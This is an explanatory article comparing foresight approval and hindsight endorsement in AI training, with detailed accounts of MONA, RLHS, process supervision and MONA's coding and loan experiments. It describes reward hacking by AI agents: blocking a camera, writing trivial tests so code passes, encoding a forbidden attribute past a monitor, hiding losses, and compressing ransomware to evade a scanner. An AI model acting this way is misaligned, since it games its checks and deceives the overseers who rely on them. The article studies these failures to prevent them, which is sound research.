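# Judging an AI's choices before or after their consequences: foresight approval and hindsight endorsement

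## What it means to judge a choice before or after its consequences

Foresight approval and hindsight endorsement are two ways of judging what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does. Someone who gives foresight approval rates an action before its consequences appear, based on what she knows and predicts. Someone who gives hindsight endorsement rates it after seeing the consequences. People often make both kinds of judgment. An ethics board approves a drug trial before anyone takes the drug, and shareholders judge a chief executive by the year's results. The choice between them matters more with AI systems because developers use the ratings to train the system to do more of what was rated highly, so a mistaken rating can change how the system behaves from then on.

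Judging an AI's choice in advance misses harms that nobody foresaw, but judging it by results gives the AI a reason to produce results the judge will accept, whether or not they are good. Two training methods published in January 2025 take opposite approaches. MONA, from Google DeepMind, trains each step on far-sighted approval, while RLHS, from Princeton University, uses feedback given after a simulated outcome.

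### Overseers, rewards and steps

The overseer is the person, group or model whose judgement decides an action's rating. These ratings matter because of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries things, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that brought more of it. In a board game the rules supply the reward, but no such rules exist for an assistant that answers questions or runs errands on a computer, so its reward often comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is commonly used to train chatbots, people compare or score responses, and the chatbot is then trained towards the ones they preferred.

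In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) divide an AI's work into steps. A step ends when the AI receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could use in deciding what to do next. One turn of a conversation is a step, and so is one request to a web server. A designer can also choose larger steps, such as one that covers a hundred mouse clicks.

Reward hacking means getting a high rating through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), an independent preprint, describes it as expected whenever training pushes hard on an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, rather than as an occasional bug. Unlike winning at chess, a goal such as "help this customer" has no exact definition, so the reward can differ from the goal in ways an AI can exploit.

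Some hacks take only one step, as when a chatbot gets a good rating by telling a user what he wants to hear. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn reward only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues use a small grid world, Camera Dropbox, in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode as soon as it detects a block going in. The agent can first slide a block in front of the camera, which earns nothing by itself, and then push both blocks into the hole to collect the reward twice.

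### Four questions in one contrast

Judging a choice before or after its consequences involves four questions: when the overseer gives her rating, what evidence she may use, whether later rewards reinforce earlier actions, and whether the judge is the person as she was before the action or as she is after it. Designers of a training method can answer these almost independently.

Timing is the most obvious difference between the two kinds of judgment, but consequences arrive one after another, so someone has to decide where "before" ends and "after" begins. Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper and an advocate of foresight approval, recommends that the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, but not how the whole task turned out. Showing her the immediate results seems safe to him and would prevent many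 silly errors. Timing alone also doesn't fully separate the two kinds of judgment, because an overseer who waits a year but never looks at what happened has no more information than she had on the first day.

The evidence behind a rating is a separate question from when the rating is given. An overseer can rely on a forecast, a simulation or the real outcome, and the more her rating rests on what actually happened, the greater its outcome dependence. Farquhar and colleagues would let forecasts draw on prediction markets, tournaments or whole research projects, provided that nobody consults the actual result of the AI's action. RLHS is an intermediate case, in which the overseer rates an action early, in real time, but after seeing consequences that a model produced. Outcome dependence is greatest in *Future-as-Label* (2026), which describes training a model to predict events and scoring it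 by how they resolved. The paper contrasts this with scoring by a second language model, which only reviews the same information. Whoever checks the resolution has facts that did not exist when the model made its prediction.

It is unsettled how much outcome dependence a foresight method can tolerate. An overseer who ran every action to its end in the real world and rated it by total reward would be doing ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* treats the range between forecasts and full outcomes as an open problem, which its experiments only begin to explore. Rating single steps doesn't ensure that a method relies on foresight, because a developer can work backwards from final results to a score for each step. Such scores look like judgements of the process but contain a lot of information about outcomes.

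The third question concerns the training procedure, and the overseer may have no part in it. In ordinary reinforcement learning an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it in the episode. Write $r_i$ for the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ for a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The action at step $i$ then earns credit of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

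Under myopic optimization, an action is credited only with $r_i$, which is the same formula with $\gamma = 0$. For three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first action with 8.1, while myopic optimization credits it with 0. The agent that blocks the camera learns to do so only under ordinary reinforcement learning.

An AI can learn to act with the future in mind in two ways, which Farquhar, Lindner and Shah name in a blog post about the MONA paper. In foresight-via-reward, the overseer includes her own estimate of an action's future usefulness in its reward. In foresight-via-optimization, the training procedure reinforces early actions that turn out to lead to later reward. In the discussion under the post, Shah described the kind of feedback and the backward flow of reward as two partly independent axes, so a developer can rate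 only the process and still pass rewards back to earlier actions. Suppose a travel assistant asks a client some questions and then proposes a trip, and an overseer rates each step in advance on how sensible it looks. If the rating of the proposal flows back to the questions, the assistant may learn to ask questions that make the proposal look good, even though every rating was foresight approval.

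An action can also change the person who judges it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging does, so it soothes them, and she ends up content with fast food. She then endorses what the assistant did, though the initial Alice might be horrified. The paper gives each state of mind $\theta$ (her preferences, beliefs, emotions and whatever else affects her evaluations) its own reward function $R_\theta$, so one event can have two scores. The choice of whose standards to use is separate from the timing of the judgment, because an observer can look at the results years later and still score them by the initial Alice's standards.

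### The two ratings as formulas

Let $s$ be the situation, $a$ the action, and $V$ the true value of everything that follows from it. Let $K_0$ be what the overseer knows when she rates the action in advance. Foresight approval is the value she expects:

$$F(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,V \mid s, a, K_0\,\right]$$

The expectation is her own, including any errors she makes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) define a person's "foresight value" in nearly the same way, as the utility she expects under her own beliefs about the world when her conversation with the AI ends. $K_0$ can therefore include things the AI has just told her. They understand the usual ratings in RLHF the same way, so someone who scores shopping advice at the end of a chat is guessing how the purchase will go.

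For hindsight endorsement, let $o_T$ be what the overseer has observed by some later time $T$, and $R_T$ the way she rates things at that time:

$$H_T(s,a) = R_T(s, a, o_T)$$

If her standards have stayed the same and she rates by her best estimate, this comes to $\mathbb{E}[V \mid s, a, K_0, o_T]$, which is the foresight formula with one more piece of evidence. Hindsight then seems to improve on foresight, but whether it does depends on the three places where $T$ appears.

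If $T$ comes too early, some of the consequences are still to come. Liang and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let the value arriving in each period lie between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, and let the overseer watch $N$ periods. When she compares two courses of action, the difference she measures lies within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true difference. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and between 0 and 1 unit of value per period, a course of action can be worth 10 units at most. The possible error is then about 3.1 units after 10 periods and less than 0.05 after 50. This bound covers only the value that has yet to arrive. It takes for granted that she has correctly observed what came before.

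A person who judges an AI's choice after its consequences may still not know what those consequences were. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example in which a person judges an agent by its log. In one run the agent's true total is $-5-r$, where $r$ is a constant, and the log is empty. The person gives probability $p$ to what really happened and $1-p$ to the innocent explanation that the agent stopped at once, which would be worth 0. With $r = 1$ and $p = 1/4$ (numbers chosen here for illustration), the true total is $-6$ but her average score is $-1.5$. Her reasoning is sound given the log, but what she observes, $o_T$, is partly a product of the AI's action.

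As for $R_T$, the subscript allows for Alice. If the action has changed the overseer's standards, $H_T$ reports the verdict of the changed person.

### Four actions, two ratings

In an invented example, an AI agent does the purchasing for a factory, and the factory's owner oversees it. She can rate a proposal before the agent carries it out or after she has seen the results, and the agent takes whichever action gets the highest rating. Action A renews a sound contract on slightly better terms. Action B moves to a cheaper supplier whose parts start to fail after a year. Action C rearranges deliveries in a way that looks muddled but works very well. Action D loses a lot of money and records the loss in an account the owner never checks, so her reports show a large profit.

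| Action | True value | Foresight rating | Hindsight rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain and sound | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B: attractive, with a hidden harm | −4 | 8 | −4 |
| C: odd-looking but excellent | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| D: makes a loss look like a gain | −10 | 2 | 12 |

An AI choosing by foresight approval picks B, and one choosing by hindsight endorsement picks D. Both are bad choices, and the owner would have wanted C. If B is unavailable, the first AI picks A, which is safe, and misses C, while the second picks C if D is unavailable.

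The figures for D assume that nobody ever discovers the deception. If the owner instead has a chance $q$ of finding the hidden account before she rates D, and then gives it its true $-10$, D's average rating is $12 - 22q$, which beats C's 10 only if $q$ is below one in eleven. Judging by results would therefore be quite safe here for an owner with decent auditors, but not if her agent is better at hiding losses than her auditors are at finding them. The figures for B also assume that the owner gives no weight to the chance of the parts failing. If she thought that chance was more than one in six, her rating of B would drop below 6 and she would choose A. She would still have no reason to approve C. The hindsight rating of B depends on her waiting until the end of the year to give it.

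B, C and D all have counterparts in the research literature. In a simulated marketplace that Liang and colleagues built, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products met his requirement for 8K resolution when neither did. He would find out only after buying, so a rating at the end of the chat is a rating of B. An example of C is the 37th move that the game program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out after the game to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that foresight approval could ever have taught AlphaGo that move. They add that judging by the result was safe in this case because the reward in Go is exactly what the designers wanted, so a win could not be a bad result that only looked good.

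Camera Dropbox is the counterpart of D. It is a case of steering, which means acting to get the judge to accept the result rather than to make the result good. It also involves several steps, whereas the table treats each action as one step. Suppose the purchasing agent opens the hidden account in January and moves the losses into it in March. If training passes the March rating back to the January step, the agent learns to open the account. If training reinforces each step only by its own reward, the January step gains nothing from March, so the agent has less reason to open the account, unless the owner approves of opening it.

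## Foresight approval: the idea, the case for it and what it cannot see

Foresight approval goes back at least to December 2014, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed what he called an approval-directed agent. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an agent, Arthur, that works for an overseer, Hugh. Before it acts, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action himself, so he can oversee many such agents at once.

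Christiano contrasts Arthur with an agent that optimizes a goal. A goal-directed agent searches for whatever brings about the outcome its owner wants, even by means the owner wouldn't understand. Arthur searches only for the action Hugh would rate highest, so consequences count only as far as Hugh would take them into account. In chess, an agent that plays to win should make good moves even when Hugh would miss their point, whereas Arthur makes the moves Hugh thinks are good. A move has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Arthur can't play better than the weaker judge of the two.

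The Hugh who sets this limit is hypothetical, however, and can be a much better judge than the real one. He can spend impractically long on a move, with powerful computers and many assistants. He can also rate how a chess program explores possible lines of play, instead of rating its final move, and Christiano thinks a program built from many small, carefully rated decisions could be much smarter than Hugh. Christiano even allows him "the benefit of hindsight", so the 2014 proposal is not pure foresight approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe their own target as similar but rule out hindsight.

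### How much the overseer has to know

About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano asked how much an overseer must know to reward the right choice. Suppose an AI must pick one of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think, and doesn't need to find out where it actually is. Christiano concludes that she must know everything the AI knows "and nothing more". Judging outcomes directly is much harder, since it could mean evaluating a future that spans billions of years and is as strange to us as our world would be to the first farmers.

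A standard fact about expectations explains why this works. Write $K_A$ for what the AI knows, and keep $K_0$ for what the overseer knows, $F$ for her foresight rating and $V$ for the true value of what follows. If $K_0$ includes everything in $K_A$, and both of them reason soundly from the same starting beliefs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a)\mid K_A\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[V \mid s,a,K_A\right]$$

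The left side of the equation is the rating the AI expects, and the right side is the value it expects. They are equal, so an AI that picks the action with the highest expected rating also picks the one with the highest expected value. Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in the left box. An overseer with the same evidence rates the left box higher. If she has also seen that the diamond is in the right box, the AI doesn't know that, so it still expects her to favour the left box and chooses as well as its own evidence allows. But if she lacks the AI's evidence and thinks the boxes equally likely, her ratings give the AI no reason to use what it knows.

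The overseer's ratings also have to reflect the stakes. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so it crosses. Suppose instead that Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for staying put and −100 for a collapse (figures chosen here for illustration). Arthur then expects −0.01 for crossing, so it stays put. Christiano also suggests that Hugh could approve of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe.

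### The case for rating actions in advance

Foresight approval is useful only if judging a plan is easier than devising one. Otherwise the AI could do little more than imitate its overseer. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he often thinks a student's research proposal is a great idea that he would never have come up with himself. He expects this kind of feedback could produce an agent much better at research than he is.

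The premise is weaker in fields where experts can measure success more easily than they can explain it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of computer chip layout. Anyone can score a finished layout by its power consumption and area, but judging the individual design decisions takes detailed expertise, which an overseer would need before she could approve them.

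The next premise is that an action gains nothing from what happens later if its whole reward comes from seeming good in advance. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant trained for its users' total satisfaction, which may nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate individual actions instead, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward of the action that caused it. The assistant might still change their preferences by accident, but training gives it no incentive to. This holds only if later rewards don't flow back to earlier actions. They did for the travel assistant, whose questions earned credit for the proposal they set up.

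Christiano adds that an overseer can correct mistakes as they appear. If Hugh, the overseer, were apathetic and evaluated proposals only superficially, Arthur, the agent, would work lackadaisically. Hugh would soon notice, unless he had approved of actions that hid the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to conceal the error, because its owner would otherwise change the goal. This argument assumes that failures show up while they are still small. People usually notice failures by looking at results, so even a strict foresight method needs hindsight as a check on the overseer, though not as a source of reward. That check comes too late for harm that is slow to appear and impossible to undo.

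### Rating the steps of a reasoning chain

People easily confuse foresight approval with process supervision, which developers of language models use. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it writes out its reasoning before its answer. Process supervision rates each step of that reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer.

Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of training a model on grade-school word problems. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a faulty step, against 11.4% of the second's. One such solution includes the nonsensical claim that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still arrives at the right total. On a harder set of problems, Lightman,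 Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a checker on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They had a model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the checker to choose one. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The checker regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the model solved only a few percent of the time, which is some evidence that judging a solution is easier than devising one.

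Neither experiment was a clean test of foresight approval. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer, so the people rating a step already knew what answer it should lead to. Lightman and colleagues also didn't use the ratings to train the model that wrote the solutions. One of Uesato and colleagues' methods came closer, because it treated every step as a separate episode and so passed no reward back from later steps. Lindner says that "process supervision" once meant something like this to some researchers, but now usually means rewarding individual steps while still optimizing their sum.

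Later work has often favoured judging final answers, at least where a computer can check them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried step-level reward models early in its work on the reasoning model R1 and dropped them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether one was correct, and they thought a learned step rater would inevitably lead to reward hacking. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of a wide range of step-reward designs, tried on three sizes of model, gave a useful training signal.

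*ScalePRM* (2025) gives two examples of this hacking. When the reward gave 40% of its weight to the average step score and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution, models wrote more and more steps, presumably because easy ones raised the average. Under a different formula, with no penalty on the number of steps, they collapsed their solutions into a single step. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that rewarding final answers works better here because a score from a trustworthy answer-checker is hard to hack, while a learned step rater can be biased or badly calibrated.

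*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) records growing interest in step-level checkers, although *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes their weaknesses as understudied. Some newer checkers learn to rate steps from outcomes alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model labels each step of a solution and then predicts whether the answer is right. It is rewarded only for the prediction but still becomes good at finding faulty steps.

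These findings count against learned step raters more than against foresight approval itself. Most come from tasks with a checkable answer, where outcome supervision works best. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback wherever there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback elsewhere. They also warn that outcome feedback looks better in mathematics than it would in other fields, because bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer in mathematics, while manipulation may well satisfy a user elsewhere.

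### Harm that no overseer predicts

The factory owner preferred Action B, the cheaper supplier, because she didn't know its parts would fail. The AI may have known, from a pattern in failure reports she had never read. In that case, it has no reason to act on what it knows unless she would approve of its doing so. If nobody could have known, the AI's choice was as good as anyone could make in advance, even though it led to harm.

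Foresight approval can protect an overseer from a harm she doesn't foresee, as long as the harmful step looks no better to her than a harmless one. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money on a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A basic monitor scans outgoing code and catches the ransomware. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a capable agent might learn to compress the code to get it past the monitor, since doing so leads to more reward later. If the agent is trained only on the overseer's far-sighted approval of each step, compressing the code earns nothing extra, because it doesn't look like progress to her.

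Action B fails that test. A rule against approving anything the owner doesn't understand wouldn't help her either, because she understands the benefit of a lower price, while the harm is hidden.

The more options an AI searches through, the more likely it is to find an action like B. Christiano argues in another Arbital post that agents of this kind are robust to errors, since even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. Ryan Carey objects in a comment that this is true of actions resembling those a person might take, but that an agent searching for the highest-rated action can choose something nobody anticipated. Suppose that one action in a thousand looks better than every honest option while hiding a serious harm. An agent that considers 10 actions has about a 1% chance of finding one, and an agent that considers 1,000 has a 63%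 chance. The overseer may judge just as well in the second case, but her mistakes decide the choice much more often. This can happen without the AI misleading her, though it could also win her approval by persuasion.

### Good moves that no overseer would credit

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that foresight approval could have taught AlphaGo to play move 37, because no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous it was. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doesn't remember the experts treating it as a blunder. Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move, and when he came back he thought hard about it instead of dismissing it. The commentators called it unusual but seemed to understand the idea once they had seen it.

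The two accounts are partly about different things, since experts can fail to predict a move and still appreciate it when they see it. An overseer only has to appreciate it, so the fact that no human would have played move 37 doesn't show that training on human approval would rule it out. But Filan also says that the experts didn't see why it was the best move, and training will favour it only if the overseer rates it above the conventional alternatives. Filan guesses that a top professional in March 2016 might have rated it highly and that a strong amateur wouldn't have. Filan's account is one well-informed viewer's memory of the match, so it weakens the example but doesn't refute it.

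Filan thinks some of the opening moves that Go programs have introduced are better examples. A player thinks he can refute such a move, but the program answers his reply with something he hadn't considered. After this has happened a few times, he realises that the opening move was sound. Seeing why can take about ten moves of looking ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200. Lindner accepts that an AI trained on approval would never learn some exceptionally good moves, but he thinks it could still become significantly superhuman, because people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing them.

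### When a stronger overseer helps

Extra time helps when the overseer already has the relevant facts and only needs to work out what follows from them. For example, a judge will often see the point of those opening moves after playing the position forward ten moves. Christiano thinks it is fine for a person to take days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds.

If the AI has evidence that the overseer lacks, she can miss it however long she thinks. Someone has to bring it to her, and Christiano hopes AI assistants will. He would start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthen both together, with each overseer approving the next improvement. This depends on weaker overseers recognising which changes are improvements. He leaves open whether a person could learn enough from a week or so of work with AI assistants to judge what a capable system proposes. An assistant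 that explains a plan could also make it sound better than it is.

A panel of experts knows more than any one member if the members know different things. Lindner suggests that a team of experts debating move 37 might have come to rate it highly. But experts can share a mistake. According to Filan, much of what players thought they knew about Go openings turned out to be wrong once programs played differently, and a panel of professionals before then would probably have unanimously rated the better moves poorly.

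Some harms leave no evidence in advance, so neither deliberation nor assistance can reveal them beforehand. If nothing about the new supplier's parts hints at a fault, the factory owner can only learn of it by using them. She could approve a small trial order first, which limits the damage and gives her evidence for her next decision. Very long deliberation might also change what the overseer cares about, so Christiano prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk.

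Researchers could test how far an AI could surpass the judge who approves its actions. Filan proposed training a Go program on the approval of a judge about as good as a strong amateur, perhaps an existing program of that strength, and measuring how much better the trained program became than its judge. Lindner called it a great experiment and thought open-source versions of AlphaGo would make it feasible, but it was only a proposal when they spoke.

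## MONA: training each step on far-sighted approval

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a method for training an AI agent on foresight approval. Farquhar and six colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in January 2025 and published it that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

MONA is meant to prevent bad behaviour that nobody notices. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by patching, which means changing the reward after someone spots the behaviour so that it is no longer rewarded. Patching fails once an agent's strategies are too strange for people to tell the good ones from the bad. In a blog post, Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight research tries to widen the beam by giving overseers better tools and assistants. MONA removes the agent's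 training incentive to step outside the beam, without widening it.

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as flattering a user. Its inventors accept this because they think that such hacks usually do less damage and that one action is easier to judge than a long series. A long series gives an agent more ways to tamper with its evaluation and can lead it into situations that no person has seen before. The designer can also limit the harm of any single hack by choosing how much an agent can do in one step.

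### From the ordinary objective to MONA's

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximizes the expected sum of rewards from step $i$ to the last step $T$, with $\gamma$ shrinking the later ones. The myopic objective keeps only the reward of the step itself, $r(s_i,a_i)$. That alone would make many agents useless, because the early steps of a long task often earn nothing. MONA therefore adds a second reward, which comes from the overseer:

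$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base the approval on what happened afterwards. In practice, one rating can cover both terms.

MONA requires few changes to ordinary training. The agent works through a whole task, and the overseer's ratings supply a reward for each step. The developer then splits the record into one-step episodes and runs a standard training algorithm on them, so no step is credited with rewards from later steps.

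In the grid world Camera Dropbox, an agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. It can score twice if it first blocks a camera. Suppose, for illustration, that it could push one block in after 5 moves, for a total of 0.95, or block the camera and push in both after 15, for 1.85. Ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the overseer scores each move by adding its immediate reward to what an honest agent could earn from there. A move towards the hole loses 0.01 and leaves 4 moves to go, so it scores −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. A move that starts to push a block towards the camera leaves an honest agent 7 moves from finishing, so it scores −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The agent therefore learns to move towards the hole, and the overseer doesn't need to know that the camera can be blocked.

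### Where the agent's foresight comes from

An agent trained this way can still pursue long plans, but the foresight comes from the reward rather than from optimization across steps, so an early action gains only the credit the overseer gives it.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the resulting plans to make sense to the overseer, even if she wouldn't have made them herself. The agent might work faster and at a larger scale than people can, or think of something new and explain why it would work. Some foresight may also come from imitating people. Developers train language models to predict one word at a time, but the models still write coherent paragraphs because they have picked up the habits of people who plan.

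Developers can also mix the two sources by letting the agent look $M$ steps ahead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})\right]$$

The agent gets credit for the actual rewards of the next $M$ steps, and the overseer's approval replaces the rewards after that. If $M$ covers the whole task, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. In their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues count the current step as part of the horizon, so a horizon of 1 means MONA itself.

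Lowering $\gamma$ would also shorten the agent's foresight, but the influence of later rewards would then fade gradually. Here that influence is meant to stop at a fixed point, though some of it gets past. Suppose the agent always looks two steps ahead. A reward three steps away is outside its view now but will be within view when it chooses its next action. The reward therefore affects that next action, which in turn affects the value of the current one. Farquhar and colleagues call the effect hard to predict but think it is probably milder than optimizing for the distant reward directly.

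### What an action gives the agent reason to control

Theorem 3.1, the main theoretical result, is about which later events the agent has an incentive to control. The proof uses a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to something its training maximizes. In the diagram, $s_i$ is the situation that the action $a_i$ produces.

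According to the theorem, a MONA agent's action $a_i$ has a control incentive only on the variables of its own step, which are $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the same action has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ to step $T$.

For the ordinary agent, the proof follows the chain $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$. Training maximizes every $r_j$, so the agent has an incentive to control every state in the chain. The MONA agent's action also affects later states; for example, a camera it blocks stays blocked. But training maximizes only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ for that action, and no arrow runs from a later state back to either reward. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive, when it acts, to control later states.

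This depends on how the overseer forms her approval. If she waited to see what happened, an arrow would run from the later states to $r^A_i$, and the agent would again have an incentive to control those states. Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control $r^A_i$ itself, for example by persuading her that a bad action will turn out well.

### What MONA can achieve and what it can't guarantee

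If the overseer's approval equals the future reward that the best possible agent would collect, MONA produces an optimal agent. If it equals the future reward that some expert would collect, MONA produces an agent that earns at least as much as the expert. This is because the agent always picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and doing so at every step can't earn less than acting as the expert does, whereas an agent that imitated the expert perfectly would only match her. Both results concern only the reward the designers wrote down, so they don't show that the agent is safe.

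No theorem shows that MONA prevents multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which looking further ahead leads an agent to a worse long-term path. In Lindner's rough description to Filan, one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and the other gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead prefers 1 to −1, so it takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9, so it takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that looks all three steps ahead takes the first path.

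The short-sighted agent does well here by luck. If the opening move of a hack happens to look best in the short term, MONA will teach the agent to make it. The team tried to rule this out with assumptions about how hard it is to stumble into a hack, but Lindner said they never found a set of assumptions they were happy with. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a hack found by accident is much less dangerous than one the training procedure searches for.

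Farquhar and colleagues also warn that the agent's goals may differ from its reward. While doing a task, an agent could conclude that it should choose an action that commits its later selves to a plan. MONA training wouldn't reward this reasoning, but the reasoning might come with other abilities that training does reward.

### Writing tests, then code

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three invented environments. In the main experiments, the two methods received identical ratings and differed only in whether a later rating could reinforce an earlier step, so any difference in results comes from that.

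In the first environment, an agent based on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. This represents cases in which the overseer needs the AI's help to measure the AI's own work. The researchers built a set of 1,149 short Python problems, each with ten to twenty reliable tests that the agent never saw, and used 649 for training and 500 for evaluation.

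A frozen copy of the same model rated the agent's ten tests. A test got 1 point if its input was valid and its expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The rater's instructions didn't mention how well the tests covered the problem. In the second step, the agent earned the fraction of its own tests that its program passed, with a small penalty for long programs. This second reward counted ten times as much as the first. The researchers also told the agent that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because the model had already trained so much on such problems that it had little room to improve.

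They ran each method with ten random seeds. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the agent to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training it repeated one test and returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. The ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent on the tests it wrote itself but lower on the hidden ones. Both agents tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced them.

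The length penalty probably made the ordinary agent's hack more attractive, since returning the list unchanged takes less code than sorting it. It also protected the MONA agent from a different hack. In some cases an agent wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA doesn't prevent this hack because it needs only one step, but the programs were long enough that the penalty outweighed the reward they gained.

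### Filan's doubt about the coding result

Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too. A trivial test can be correct, so a rater that judged only correctness would give easy and thorough tests the same score. MONA training would then neither encourage nor discourage easy tests.

Lindner replied that the rater probably favours more comprehensive tests as well as correct ones, and that this is probably the main reason the MONA agent didn't end up writing trivial tests. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. The rater's prompt asks for an average of the scores for each test, but it also describes that average as the suite's "overall quality and effectiveness", which may have led the rater to judge more broadly.

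Lindner defended the rater as a fair model of a person, who might not be able to assess a set of tests properly but would find it odd to see the same one ten times. Even if the rater judged only correctness, he would expect the model to keep its initial habit of writing varied tests, since nothing would push it away from that. Filan wasn't sure, because trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write. He said that if real-world overseers rated the preparations for a hack as highly as honest work, much would depend on what models happened to try first. Lindner doesn't expect such ties, because he thinks the honest strategy will usually get a somewhat higher rating, even from a noisy judge.

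The comparison between the two methods still holds despite this doubt, because ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rater, and the rater's leaning didn't stop the agent from learning to write trivial tests. But the quality of the MONA agent's tests seems to depend on that leaning or on the model's habits. A rater that preferred short, simple tests would have taught the MONA agent to write trivial ones in a single step.

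### Loan decisions

The second environment represents cases in which an agent appears to follow an approved process while using forbidden information. The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads an invented loan application and summarizes it. It then accepts or rejects the application, seeing only its summary. A second copy of the model monitors the summary and penalizes any mention or hint of the applicant's nationality.

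The researchers generated the applications so that the agent could earn more reward by using nationality. They first marked each application for acceptance if income exceeded expenses, then reversed 30% of these marks at random. They made every applicant whose final mark was acceptance Welsh and every other applicant English. Cash flow therefore predicts the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality always does. The agent earned 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best it could average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

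Across five random seeds, the ordinarily trained agent used nationality, the forbidden attribute, in its decisions without the monitor detecting it, while the MONA agent did not use it. Both agents almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty. The ordinary agent's decisions were nearly always right, which should be impossible without nationality, while the MONA agent got about the best score possible without it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

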